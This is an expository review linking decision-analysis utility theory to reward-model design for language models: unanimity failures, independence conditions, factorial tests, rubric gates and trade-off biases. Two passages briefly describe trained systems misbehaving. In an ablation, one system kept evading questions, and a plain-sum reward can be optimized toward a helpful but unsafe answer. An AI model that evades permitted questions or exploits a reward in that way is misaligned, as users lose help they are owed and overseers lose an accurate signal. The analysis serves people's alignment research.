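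A Bradley-Terry model that can assign any score to each response respects unanimity. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with full data, it ranks responses by how often a random rater prefers them to a random rival. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to that response. A therefore wins at least as often as B against every other response and beats B every time, so the model ranks A above B.

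Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others. In 2024 Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting weights under Bradley-Terry and a wide class of other losses can reverse a unanimous preference. According to Rawat, the proof includes two responses that differ by a vanishingly small amount and shows that the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order to all the voters.

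Hollender and Kraiczy give a simpler example with one rater and three responses. As an illustration, suppose the rater's own weights are 0.5 on the first feature and 1 on the second, and the squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1.

| Response | Features | Rater's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rater prefers B to C, but the fitted model scores C higher. The best fit puts almost all its weight on the first feature, because this separates A widely from B and C and lowers the loss on those two comparisons to about 0.3 each. B and C are so alike that the loss on their comparison stays between 0.62 and 0.77 whatever the weights, so ranking them correctly would reduce the loss only slightly. With several raters, nobody has to impose the limit on the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, the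 votes on the losing side heavily penalize a large score gap, which keeps the weights small.

Unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, provided the network's parameters have a suitable upper limit. Their theorems assume a smooth, strictly convex loss that is bounded below and increasing at zero, which covers Bradley-Terry. Three voters and two features are enough for a counterexample, but the number of responses it needs grows with the model, from eight for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for one of degree 10. The theorems therefore show that no fixed size guarantees unanimity on all data, but not whether a large model would fail on a particular dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to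 deeper networks that work from fixed features, and to transformers of fixed architecture, the type of network behind language models.

They also prove that a weighted-sum reward always respects unanimity, even on pairs absent from the data, under three conditions: at least two voters differ, the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, and the distance between the two responses is the same in every comparison. Under these conditions, no kind of comparison can dominate the fit as A's did in the example. If the distances vary, unanimity can fail. Developers can equalize the distances by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

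These theorems establish that failures are possible, but not how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured their frequency on real preferences from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The researchers took 500 questions at a time, turned each statement into 768 numerical features, and fitted a weighted-sum reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of majority preferences. A method designed to avoid such reversals cut these figures to 0.44% and 1.72% on the same data, so most of the errors came from the fitting method, not the features.

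Part of the remainder may be unavoidable. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted sum can produce only two of the six possible rankings, neither of which puts the middle response first. A reward of this kind based on length alone could never favor a medium-length answer. The weighted-sum model in their experiment is also much simpler than the fully trained networks most developers use, so 2.24% may be a poor guide for those networks. Unanimity is rare in large groups of raters, so a tester may have to construct dominant pairs instead of finding them in the data.

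### Choices held back for testing

Decision analysts were comparing fitted functions with people's choices long before reward models existed. In an early case, Yntema and Klem checked twenty pilots' utility functions against forty choices each. Keeney reports that they built each function from three curves and eight scaling constants. The cloud ceiling ranged from 100 to 5,000 feet, visibility from a quarter of a mile to five miles, and remaining fuel from 15 to 250 gallons.

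This test was stricter in one respect than the accuracy benchmarks for reward models, because the choices used to test each function were of a different kind from the questions used to build it. A reward model is usually tested on the same kind of comparison it was trained on. The test also compared each function with the choices of the pilot it described, whereas a benchmark generally pools the judgments of its raters.

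Forty pairs is a small sample, though. If a function were wrong on one pair in a hundred, a random sample of forty would include none of those pairs about two times in three, and an optimizer could still find them. Whether higher accuracy on held-out choices leads to better results after training is a separate empirical question.

Muslimani and colleagues propose a finer measure of agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where a trajectory is a complete run of an agent's behavior. A person ranks some runs, or gambles over runs, and the reward function ranks the same ones. In the simplest case, with no ties, the coefficient is:

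(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The self-driving example has four options: a safe trip, staying parked, a crash, and the risky trip. These make six pairs, and the reward function disagrees with a cautious person on only one of them, the risky trip versus staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it contains the same information as the accuracy, which is 83% here. The full version also adjusts for ties. It requires the person's ranking to be transitive, so it cannot detect a rater whose preferences form a cycle.

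Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tested whether the coefficient was useful by choosing between pairs of reward functions for a small simulated world in which an agent looks for food and water. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent in 65% of cases. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so in 93%. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows how much a reliable ranking helps, and a real person's ranking might be less reliable.

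*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, did use human judgments, which were one researcher's choices between video clips. Eleven practitioners used these choices to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when the practitioner had not. Both groups could see the total reward for each clip, so the coefficient only summarized what was already on the screen. With five people in one group and six in the other, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

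The same researchers also used the coefficient as a training objective, training a reward model to maximize its agreement with the human choices. A developer who does this needs a fresh set of choices for testing, because agreement on the training choices is no longer an independent check. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing learned rewards with the true reward, which is known in simulated robot tasks. The coefficients ranged from about zero, no better than chance, to 0.88. All three studies concern agents in games and simulators. Applying the coefficient to a reward model for language would be a small step, since accuracy benchmarks already collect the necessary choices.

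## Independence conditions for scoring attributes separately

A reward model that adds separate attribute scores, like a rubric that awards two points for clarity, gives a wrong answer as much credit for clarity as a correct one. This makes sense only if clarity is worth the same in both. Agreement with held-out choices may not reveal whether it is, because a sum can rank ordinary responses well and still misrank unusual ones. Decision analysts ask the person whose preferences are being modeled, and they have exact conditions for when separate scoring is valid.

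### Three kinds of independence

Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if preferences among certain outcomes that differ only in those two don't depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed. Suppose a reader finds an answer with accuracy 8 and clarity 5 exactly as good as one with accuracy 7 and clarity 7 when both are curt. If she still finds them equally good when both are polite, and the same holds for all such pairs, then accuracy and clarity are preferentially independent of politeness.

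A confident tone breaks the independence condition because the trade-off between confidence and clarity depends on accuracy. Readers might give up a little clarity for a more confident tone when an answer is correct, but when it is wrong they are better off with a hesitant tone and might give up clarity to get it. Similarly, the value of raising junior pay at Woodward-Clyde depended on everyone else's raises.

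An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among gambles on it do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney checked this with the nurse at Cambridge Hospital and found that it held for both shortage and outdating, so her preferences among gambles on shortage did not depend on how much blood went out of date.

Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives an example that violates utility independence. A hypothetical cancer patient cares about consumption and quality of life. At full quality of life, the patient values a coin flip between nothing and $1 million the same as $500,000 for certain. At a quality of life of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Abbas's formula lowers that certain amount to about $410,000, which means the patient becomes more cautious about money as health declines.

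Additive independence is the most demanding condition. It holds if preferences among gambles depend only on the chances of each attribute's levels taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. Consider two coin flips:

- both attributes at their best, or both at their worst
- the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, or the reverse

Each attribute has a 50% chance of its best level in either coin flip, so additive independence requires the person to find the two flips equally good. A relief agency that cares only about the expected number of meals delivered would be indifferent between a flip that feeds both of two towns or neither and a flip that feeds one town or the other. For retained earnings and the retirement plan, Nair would have preferred the flip that guarantees the best level of one of them. With the other attributes at their worst levels, his constants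 give that flip an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.44, or about 0.56, while the all-or-nothing flip gets 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

### Keeney's theorem and the sign of k

Keeney proved that a modest set of these conditions determines the formula. With three or more attributes, choose one of them, say accuracy. Suppose that accuracy paired with each other attribute in turn is preferentially independent of the remaining ones, and that accuracy is utility independent of all the others. The utility function must then be either the weighted sum or the multiplicative formula that Keeney used at Woodward-Clyde:

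weighted sum: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

multiplicative: 1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂) … (1 + k·kₙuₙ)

With ten attributes, the analyst must check nine pairs of attributes, plus gambles on a single attribute, and no question varies more than two attributes. With two attributes, the theorem requires each to be utility independent of the other.

Setting every uᵢ to 1 gives the equation for k:

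1 + k = (1 + k·k₁)(1 + k·k₂) … (1 + k·kₙ)

If the scaling constants add up to 1, the weighted sum applies. If they add up to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0, and if they add up to less, k is positive. The meaning of the sign is easiest to see with two attributes, where the multiplicative form expands to:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

If the constants for accuracy and clarity are both 0.4, the last term must add the missing 0.2 when both attributes are at their best, so k is 1.25. Moving accuracy from worst to best then adds 0.4 to the score of an unclear answer and 0.6 to that of a clear one. A positive k means that the attributes are complements, each worth more when the other is good. If both constants are 0.7, k is about −0.82, and the same improvement adds 0.7 for an unclear answer but only 0.3 for a clear one. A negative k means that the attributes are substitutes, as at Woodward-Clyde,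 where money in the bank could make up for most other shortcomings.

Someone with a positive k prefers the all-or-nothing coin flip, and someone with a negative k prefers the flip that guarantees one good attribute. Additive independence rules out both preferences and leaves only the weighted sum.

### Sums that rank and sums that measure

The conditions are much weaker for sure outcomes. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, restate the standard result that, with three or more attributes, some sum of attribute values ranks outcomes correctly if and only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. The multiplicative form is consistent with this result because taking logarithms turns its product into a sum, so it ranks sure outcomes in the same order as a sum of suitably transformed attribute scores.

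With two attributes, preferential independence is too weak. It says little more than that extra clarity is good at any level of accuracy, which is true of countless formulas that no sum can imitate. A sum then needs a further condition, which decision analysts call corresponding trade-offs. Suppose a reader finds these pairs of (accuracy, clarity) equally good:

- (6, 4) and (5, 5)
- (6, 7) and (5, 9)
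- (9, 4) and (7, 5)

Suppose a reader's judgments imply that, in any sum of separate accuracy and clarity scores, raising accuracy from 5 to 6 is worth as much as raising clarity from 4 to 5 or from 7 to 9. Suppose they also imply that raising accuracy from 7 to 9 is worth as much as raising clarity from 4 to 5. Raising either attribute from 7 to 9 must then be worth the same amount, so the reader must find (9, 7) and (7, 9) equally good, where the first number is accuracy. If she does not, no sum of separate scores fits her preferences, whatever the shape of the scoring curves. A third attribute makes this check unnecessary, because the analyst can measure every step in units of that attribute, and preferential independence keeps those measurements stable.

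Scores that rank outcomes correctly may still not measure how much better one outcome is than another. For that, Dyer and Sarin (1979) also require difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute adds the same value whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life at quality × √years × a factor for consumption. This person's preferences satisfy preferential independence, but raising quality from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about seven times as much value to a fifty-year life as to a one-year life.

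Ignoring this can produce the wrong ranking. An analyst who asks someone which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1 will naturally hear 0.6. But a sum that ranks lives correctly needs a halfway point of 0.447, which the analyst would get only by asking how many years the person would give up for each half of the improvement. Smith and Dyer think almost nobody asks these questions, because they are so hard to answer. They cite a model for the US Air Force that compared 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes, in which project teams agreed on the shape of each attribute's curve separately.

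Raters usually score a language model's response on one attribute at a time, for example giving it 4 out of 5 for clarity without considering how much accuracy a point of clarity is worth. Adding these ratings assumes difference independence. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of reward gaps, so the assumption affects training as well as ranking. Some economists doubt that strength of preference means anything, since no choice between two options reveals it. Reward gaps can be inferred from how often raters pick one response over another, but only if the raters' errors follow the pattern that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

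### Asking the person

The procedure is similar for each condition. The analyst finds two things the person considers equal, changes the levels of the other attributes, and asks whether the person still considers the two things equal.

| Condition | Starting point | Change | The condition survives if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | Two equally good combinations of accuracy and clarity, both curt | Make both polite | They are still equally good |
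| Utility independence | The certainty equivalent of a gamble on clarity, at low accuracy | Raise accuracy | The certainty equivalent is the same |
| Additive independence | The all-or-nothing coin flip and the one-or-the-other coin flip | Try other pairs of levels | The two flips are always equally good |
| Difference independence | Two equally large improvements, one in clarity and one in politeness, at low accuracy | Raise accuracy for the clarity improvement only | The improvements are still equally large |

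One clear change in the answer refutes an independence condition. Analysts repeat the question at several levels, including the extremes, because an unchanged answer supports the condition only at the levels they tried.

### A factorial test for reward models

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. "Explicit" aggregation is the usual weighted sum of points, which assumes that criteria contribute additively. "Implicit" aggregation does not assume this, because it gives a judge the whole list of criteria, with the importance of each, and asks for one overall score. An implicit judge or an ordinary scalar reward model could treat clarity as worthless in a wrong answer, so a tester has to examine the scores to find out whether it does.

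A factorial design, which tries every combination of the chosen levels, does this with eight versions of a response. The tester varies two attributes at two levels each, then repeats the four versions at another level of a third attribute. In this table of invented rewards, the two attributes are tone and clarity and the third is accuracy:

| | Hesitant, unclear | Confident, unclear | Hesitant, clear | Confident, clear |
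|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Inaccurate | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The interaction between tone and clarity measures how far their effects depart from a sum:

interaction = r(confident, clear) − r(confident, unclear) − r(hesitant, clear) + r(hesitant, unclear)

It is zero in both rows, so this reward model is perfectly additive in tone and clarity. The model also scores the confident, unclear version 0.2 higher than the hesitant, clear one in both rows, which implies that 55% of raters would choose the confident version. The tester then asks people to make the same choice. If 60% choose the confident version when the answer is accurate but only 15% do when it is inaccurate, their preference reverses and the reward model does not capture the reversal. A reward model must match the pattern in people's choices to pass, so this one fails because people's preferences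 are not additive.

A reversal is the clearest result because it violates preferential independence without assuming any theory of rater error. Subtler differences appear only in the size of the reward gaps. Suppose 95% of people choose the accurate version when both versions are clear, and 80% do when both are unclear. Under Bradley-Terry, these rates imply reward gaps of 2.9 and 1.4. The difference between the gaps, about 1.6 before rounding, is the interaction that the reward model should reproduce. Training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, but this constant cancels out of the interaction, so the tester can average the results over many prompts.

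The design depends on edits that change only the intended attribute. Before using the eight versions, the tester should have raters confirm that the "unclear" ones are no less accurate than the clear ones. If the reward model outputs separate attribute scores, the tester can also check whether rewriting for clarity changes the accuracy score. Even if the model's formula adds these scores, the total may not be additive in the attributes themselves if each score responds to several of them.

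*PRISM* (2026) applies this arithmetic to a generative judge. For each of the fifteen pairs among six attributes, the researchers told the judge to put more or less weight on each attribute, in all four combinations. The effects were not additive. The typical interaction was 30% as large as the typical main effect with "slight" wording and 34% as large with the standard wording. But the researchers varied only the instructions, not the responses, so the result is evidence of how a judge combines instructions and little evidence of how it combines qualities of a response. Comparing a reward model's interactions with people's trade-offs at different levels of a third attribute is a proposal by analogy with Keeney's procedure.

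### A response that is helpful and unsafe

Suppose a system scores helpfulness and safety from 0 to 10 and gives each a weight of one half. A response with 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety scores 5 overall, and so does a response with 5 for both. Few people would call them equally good if the first is a fluent recipe for a dangerous mixture of cleaning products. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0 for the first response and 25 for the second.

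Changing the weights would not solve the problem, because for any weight w on helpfulness, the unsafe response ties with a response that scores 10w on both attributes. With 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, for example, the unsafe response scores 3, so it ranks below (5, 5) but ties with (3, 3).

The example counts against adding raw scores, but adding nonlinear transformations of the scores can handle it. Adding square roots gives about 3.2 for the unsafe response and 4.5 for the balanced one. As long as both scores are positive, multiplying them ranks responses the same way as adding their logarithms. Keeney's multiplicative form also prefers the balanced response whenever k is positive. With both scaling constants at 0.2, k is 15, and the unsafe and balanced responses have utilities of 0.2 and 0.35, respectively.

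The plain product needs scores with a meaningful zero. Responses at (9, 1) and (3, 3) tie at 9, but if we add 1 to every score, the products become 20 and 16. Scores from Bradley-Terry training have no natural zero, and they can be negative, so two scores of −3 give the same product as two scores of 3. Even with a meaningful zero, the product ignores helpfulness when safety is zero. Abbas describes attributes that should combine this way, such as health and consumption, where the worst level of either makes the whole outcome as bad as possible. Treating politeness this way would be unreasonable.

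### Correlated scores and dependent preferences

Correlation describes the responses in a sample, whereas preferential independence describes what someone wants, so one cannot be inferred from the other. Accuracy and clarity may be correlated because capable systems produce both, while a reader still trades one for the other at the same rate whatever the tone. If a tester assigns a confident tone at random to accurate and inaccurate answers, tone and accuracy are uncorrelated, but readers still want confidence only in the accurate answers.

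Correlation between attributes can indicate double counting. Cooke (2005), in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, gives the extreme case of a decision that counts cost once in US dollars and again in euros. He adds that anyone who wants to rig such an exercise can propose many criteria that all favor the same option. The remedy is to reweight the criteria or merge them, as Keeney and Nair did with two retirement-plan attributes.

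Cooke also offers an example against weighted sums, in which a person would close a dirty factory when unemployment is low and pollution is high, but keep it open when unemployment is high and pollution is low. These choices rule out a fixed exchange rate between unemployment and pollution, but a sum of curved scores can still fit them. Suppose the harm from each problem is the square of its level, where 1 is low and 3 is high, and closing the factory lowers pollution by one level and raises unemployment by one. With high pollution and low unemployment, closing removes 9 − 4 = 5 units of harm and adds 4 − 1 = 3, so it reduces total harm. With low pollution and high unemployment, closing removes 1 − 0 = 1 and adds 16 − 9 = 7, so it increases total harm.

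The same distinction applies to ArmoRM, a reward model with nineteen labelled attribute scores. A 2026 analysis of 1,600 responses found that the scores cluster into about five groups. Helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94, and safety, honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness formed one group. This is good evidence that the labels overlap. With equal weights, the four safety-related scores would receive 4/19 (21%) of the total weight for something close to a single quality. ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt, which may offset some of this extra weight.

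Adding the scores is appropriate only if people's trade-off between, say, safety and helpfulness stays the same at every level of correctness. This can't be determined from the clusters or from any correlation among the model's scores. The correlation also makes it harder to test with ordinary data. If two scores are jointly normal with a rank correlation of 0.94, only about one response in ten is above the median on one and below it on the other, compared with one in two for unrelated scores. Interactions can be detected only with such mixed responses, so a tester has to write them.

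Strongly correlated criteria may also need a different kind of formula. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats a rubric like an exam, in which every criterion gives evidence about one underlying quality, but some give more than others. The method estimates that quality from the pattern of passes and failures instead of adding the points. On four sets of rubric tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average than one trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The approach suits criteria that measure the same thing. It would not suit helpfulness and safety if they are separate goals, because doing well on one would not be evidence of doing well on the other.

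### Changing how the scores combine

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, kept the sum and bent one of its curves. Their Inada reward transformation takes its name from conditions in economics under which the first units of a good are worth a great deal and later units less and less. For a reward r and a threshold τ, the version they chose is:

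above the threshold: ln(r − τ + 1)

at or below the threshold: 2(r − τ)

They set τ to 0 and transformed only the harmlessness score. A response with helpfulness 6 and harmlessness −3 has a plain sum of 3, as does one with helpfulness 2 and harmlessness 1. After the transformation, the first totals 0 and the second about 2.7.

The researchers used a small open model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, for the system and both reward models. A larger Gemma model compared the system's responses with those from a system trained on the plain sum. It rated the new responses more harmless in 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, but 55% of the comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 61%. The figure for helpfulness was 52%, so safety improved with no apparent loss of helpfulness. The system trained on the plain sum had produced some odd responses, including a medical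 disclaimer in a chat about food and culture.

Two further runs tested the parts of the transformation separately. Without the doubled penalty for low scores, the system won only 7% of untied comparisons on helpfulness, because it kept evading the question. Without the flattening of high scores, its win rate was 57% on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. The average of these two rates is slightly higher than with the full transformation, so the penalty seems to account for most of the benefit. The method also uses zero as a threshold, although the scale's zero is arbitrary, and a score of −1 may mean different things for different prompts.

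Other researchers have kept the curves straight and adjusted the weights. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules and found that rules with more evenly spread ratings predicted people's preferences less accurately. The correlation between a rule's entropy, a measure of this spread, and its accuracy was −0.96 in one dataset and −0.84 in another. They weighted each rule in proportion to e^(−entropy/2), so one extra unit of entropy reduces a rule's weight by about 39%.

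The resulting reward model was right on 88.5% of the safety comparisons in RewardBench, a standard benchmark, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a small trained network. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five test sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights. These results concern which ratings are informative, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. Low entropy is an imperfect guide to importance, because a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although it cannot affect any ranking.

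Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a shared network to produce an overall score, learned from comparisons, and a set of attribute scores, learned from ratings. With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter base model, joint training raised the overall score's average on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the plain average of the attribute scores rose from 66.0 to 79.9.

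Zhang and colleagues also ran best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses, treating a larger reward model's score as the true score. In one setting, as selection became stronger, the true score fell when the ordinary reward model chose the responses but kept rising when the jointly trained one did. This happened even when they used only the jointly trained model's overall score, which suggests that the benefit came from better features inside the network rather than the formula for combining scores. Averaging two separately trained models was less reliable, and in one best-of-n experiment it did worse than the comparison model alone because the attribute model was weak. The attribute average weights a point of verbosity the same as a point of correctness, and the experiments did not test this assumption.

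Work on rubrics has more directly questioned adding up criterion scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the central problem compensation, meaning that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose the medical rubric that gives five points for naming a dangerous drug interaction also gives one point for each of eight minor virtues. A response with all eight minor virtues but no warning scores 8/13, or 0.62, which is higher than the 7/13, or 0.54, for a response with the warning and two minor virtues. To address this, the paper groups criteria that must all hold and scores each group as a single item.

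*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate instead. The reward is the usual weighted sum, but it becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if at least two are only partly satisfied, so the response with no warning gets zero. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of which criteria depend on which and adjusts each score accordingly. A response that names the wrong drug might then lose its credit for explaining the danger well. Both methods write a preferential dependence into the formula, but the rubric designer chooses it, and neither method involves asking people whether their trade-offs really change in that way.

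Even when adding attribute scores is appropriate, the judge can distort the total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad correctly on every criterion but by different margins. If it gives good and bad responses 0.9 and 0.1 for accuracy but 0.6 and 0.4 for clarity, accuracy counts four times as much as clarity under equal weights.

### When a sum is good enough

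Keeney thought that with four or more attributes, analysts could realistically assess only the weighted sum and the multiplicative form, and that these might be good approximations even where the independence conditions did not hold exactly. A formula with a separate constant for every interaction among ten attributes would need 1,023 constants, each based on someone's answers. He also suggested using different formulas for different regions of the attribute space, which is roughly what a gate does when it treats unsafe responses separately.

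The algebra of the product shows how good the approximation can be. For helpfulness h and safety s:

h × s = 7h + 7s − 49 + (h − 7)(s − 7)

If both scores lie between 6 and 8, the last term is never larger than 1 in size, while the product runs from 36 to 64. A weighted sum would therefore rank almost every pair of such responses the same way as the product, and a benchmark made up of them could hardly distinguish the two rules. At (10, 0) the last term is −21, so the sum part gives 21 although the product is 0. The sum part also gives 21 at (5, 5), where the product is 25.

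Optimization can move a system from the first region to the second. Suppose each added point of safety lowers helpfulness by 1.1 points, so that h = 10 − 1.1s. The plain sum is then 10 − 0.1s, which is highest when safety is zero, while the product is highest near h = 5 and s = 4.5. Moving from there to h = 10 and s = 0 raises the sum by less than 5% but lowers the product from about 23 to zero. A sum is most dangerous when the system can trade one attribute for another at a nearly constant rate and people would not accept the trade beyond a certain point. If each further gain in helpfulness required giving up more and more safety, even a plain sum could lead to a balanced response.

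A stricter formula also has drawbacks. Under a gate, every response that fails an essential criterion scores zero, so training cannot distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The judge's mistakes also matter more. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge recognizes success on each 95% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect response passes the gate only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. In a sum, each of these mistakes would lower the score by only a few points.

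## Trade-off probes and exchange rates between attributes

A reward can have the right formula but the wrong weights. Even if people's preferences fit a weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and length, someone has to decide what change in length makes up for a lost point of accuracy. Decision analysts ask people for such exchange rates, check whether the answers are consistent, and show people what their answers imply.

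### Asking for an exchange rate

A trade-off probe is a question about how much of one attribute would make up for a stated loss in another. Nair answered one when he said that retained earnings of 3% would make up for the worst retirement plan. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes twelve mistakes people often make in these judgments and suggests how to avoid them.

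McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, expresses a trade-off as a ratio of slopes:

value of one unit of A, in units of B = (utility gained per unit of A) / (utility gained per unit of B)

If a traveler would pay up to $50 more for a ticket to save an hour, saving an hour raises their utility as much as saving $50. When utility is nonlinear, this exchange rate depends on the starting price and travel time. The second hour saved may be worth less than the first, for example, so a trade-off question has to state both starting levels.

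An ordinary choice gives only a limit on the exchange rate. McGeachie describes a shopper who prefers a $1,500 laptop with a 3 GHz processor to a $2,000 one with 3.4 GHz, other things being equal. The extra 0.4 GHz is therefore worth less than $500 to him, or less than $1,250 per GHz. If he chose the faster laptop at a smaller price difference, that choice would give a lower limit. Reward models also learn from choices between two options, but the two responses usually differ in many attributes at once, so a single comparison rarely limits any one exchange rate.

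### Weights and ranges

Woodward-Clyde's committee set its 1972 weights without considering ranges, but a weight gives an exchange rate only together with the range it covers. If every attribute scores along a straight line:

value of one unit of A, in units of B = (weight of A / range of A) / (weight of B / range of B)

Suppose accuracy ranges from 5 to 10 correct facts with a weight of 0.6, and brevity ranges from 1,100 words down to 100 with a weight of 0.4. A fact is then worth 0.12 and a word saved is worth 0.0004, so one more correct fact justifies 300 extra words. If the longest answer under consideration is only 600 words and the weights stay the same, a word saved is worth 0.0008 and a fact justifies only 150 extra words. The reader's preferences have not changed, so the weights have to become 0.75 and 0.25 to keep the rate at 300.

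Swing weighting includes each attribute's range in the question. The person starts by choosing which attribute to move first from its worst level to its best, the same choice Nair faced. They give that swing 100 points and rate the other swings relative to it.

*Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018) describes using swing weights with international experts to rank seven categories of dry food by their overall impact, including the disease they cause. Disease burden ran from about 18 years of healthy life lost in past outbreaks, for seeds, to about 136 for dried protein products, so the weight on disease applied to a difference of 118 healthy years. If the experts had left out dried protein products, nuts would have been the worst category, at about 119 years, and the range would have shrunk to 100. The weight on disease should then have fallen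 by 15% relative to the weight on any attribute whose range stayed the same.

### How people's trade-offs go wrong

When an attribute's range changes, people adjust its weight less than they should. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of an attribute and measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if the weight does not change and 1 if it changes as much as theory requires. According to Monat's (2009) review of this literature in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. People adjusted less when they stated the ratios between weights directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression.

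The wording of the question greatly affects how much people adjust their weights to the ranges of the attributes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Asking people how important each attribute was gave a range-sensitivity index of 0.12, swing weights gave 0.62, and trade-off questions gave between 0.63 and 0.78. But trade-off questions also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods, so their better response to ranges does not make them unbiased.

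Monat shows with a choice between three cars how much damage a poor adjustment can do. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The prices are $16,100 for the Accord, $16,000 for the Saturn and $15,900 for the Cavalier. If each attribute's scale runs from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, the $200 price difference fills the whole price scale. These are the scores under Monat's weights for different degrees of adjustment:

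| Adjustment to the ranges | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62, as for Fischer's swing weights | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Cavalier is the worst car on every attribute except price, where it is about 1% cheaper than the Accord. It still wins narrowly when the buyer adjusts the weights as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weights. Monat chose the numbers to produce this result, and notes that adjusting the weights poorly often leaves the final choice unchanged.

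Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the person can realistically imagine, so that ordinary importance weights always refer to the same range. For televisions, a price scale from $4,000 to $6,000 would give sets at $5,050 and $5,200 similar scores, 4.75 and 4.0 out of 10. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron that Monat reviews, people ignored the stated range when giving weights, as they would if they had a fixed range of their own in mind. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for stated ranges.

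A second bias depends on which attribute the person adjusts. *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (Delquié, 1993) found that people gave different exchange rates when they adjusted X to offset a change in Y than when they adjusted Y to offset a change in X. The data supported the explanation that people give extra weight to the attribute they adjust.

Suppose that, without this effect, a reader would value one correct fact as much as cutting 200 words. When we ask how many words we would have to cut to make up for four lost facts, she gives extra weight to words and says 600, or 150 words per fact. When we ask how many more correct facts would make up for 800 extra words, she gives extra weight to facts and says three, or about 267 words per fact. Converting four facts into words at her first rate and back at her second gives 2.25 facts.

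A tester can detect this bias by asking the question in both directions. If the bias is equally strong each way, the geometric mean of the two rates removes it, and here √(150 × 267) gives back 200. Delquié later designed a question format to reduce the bias during the interview (*Bi-Matching*, 1997).

### The chained check

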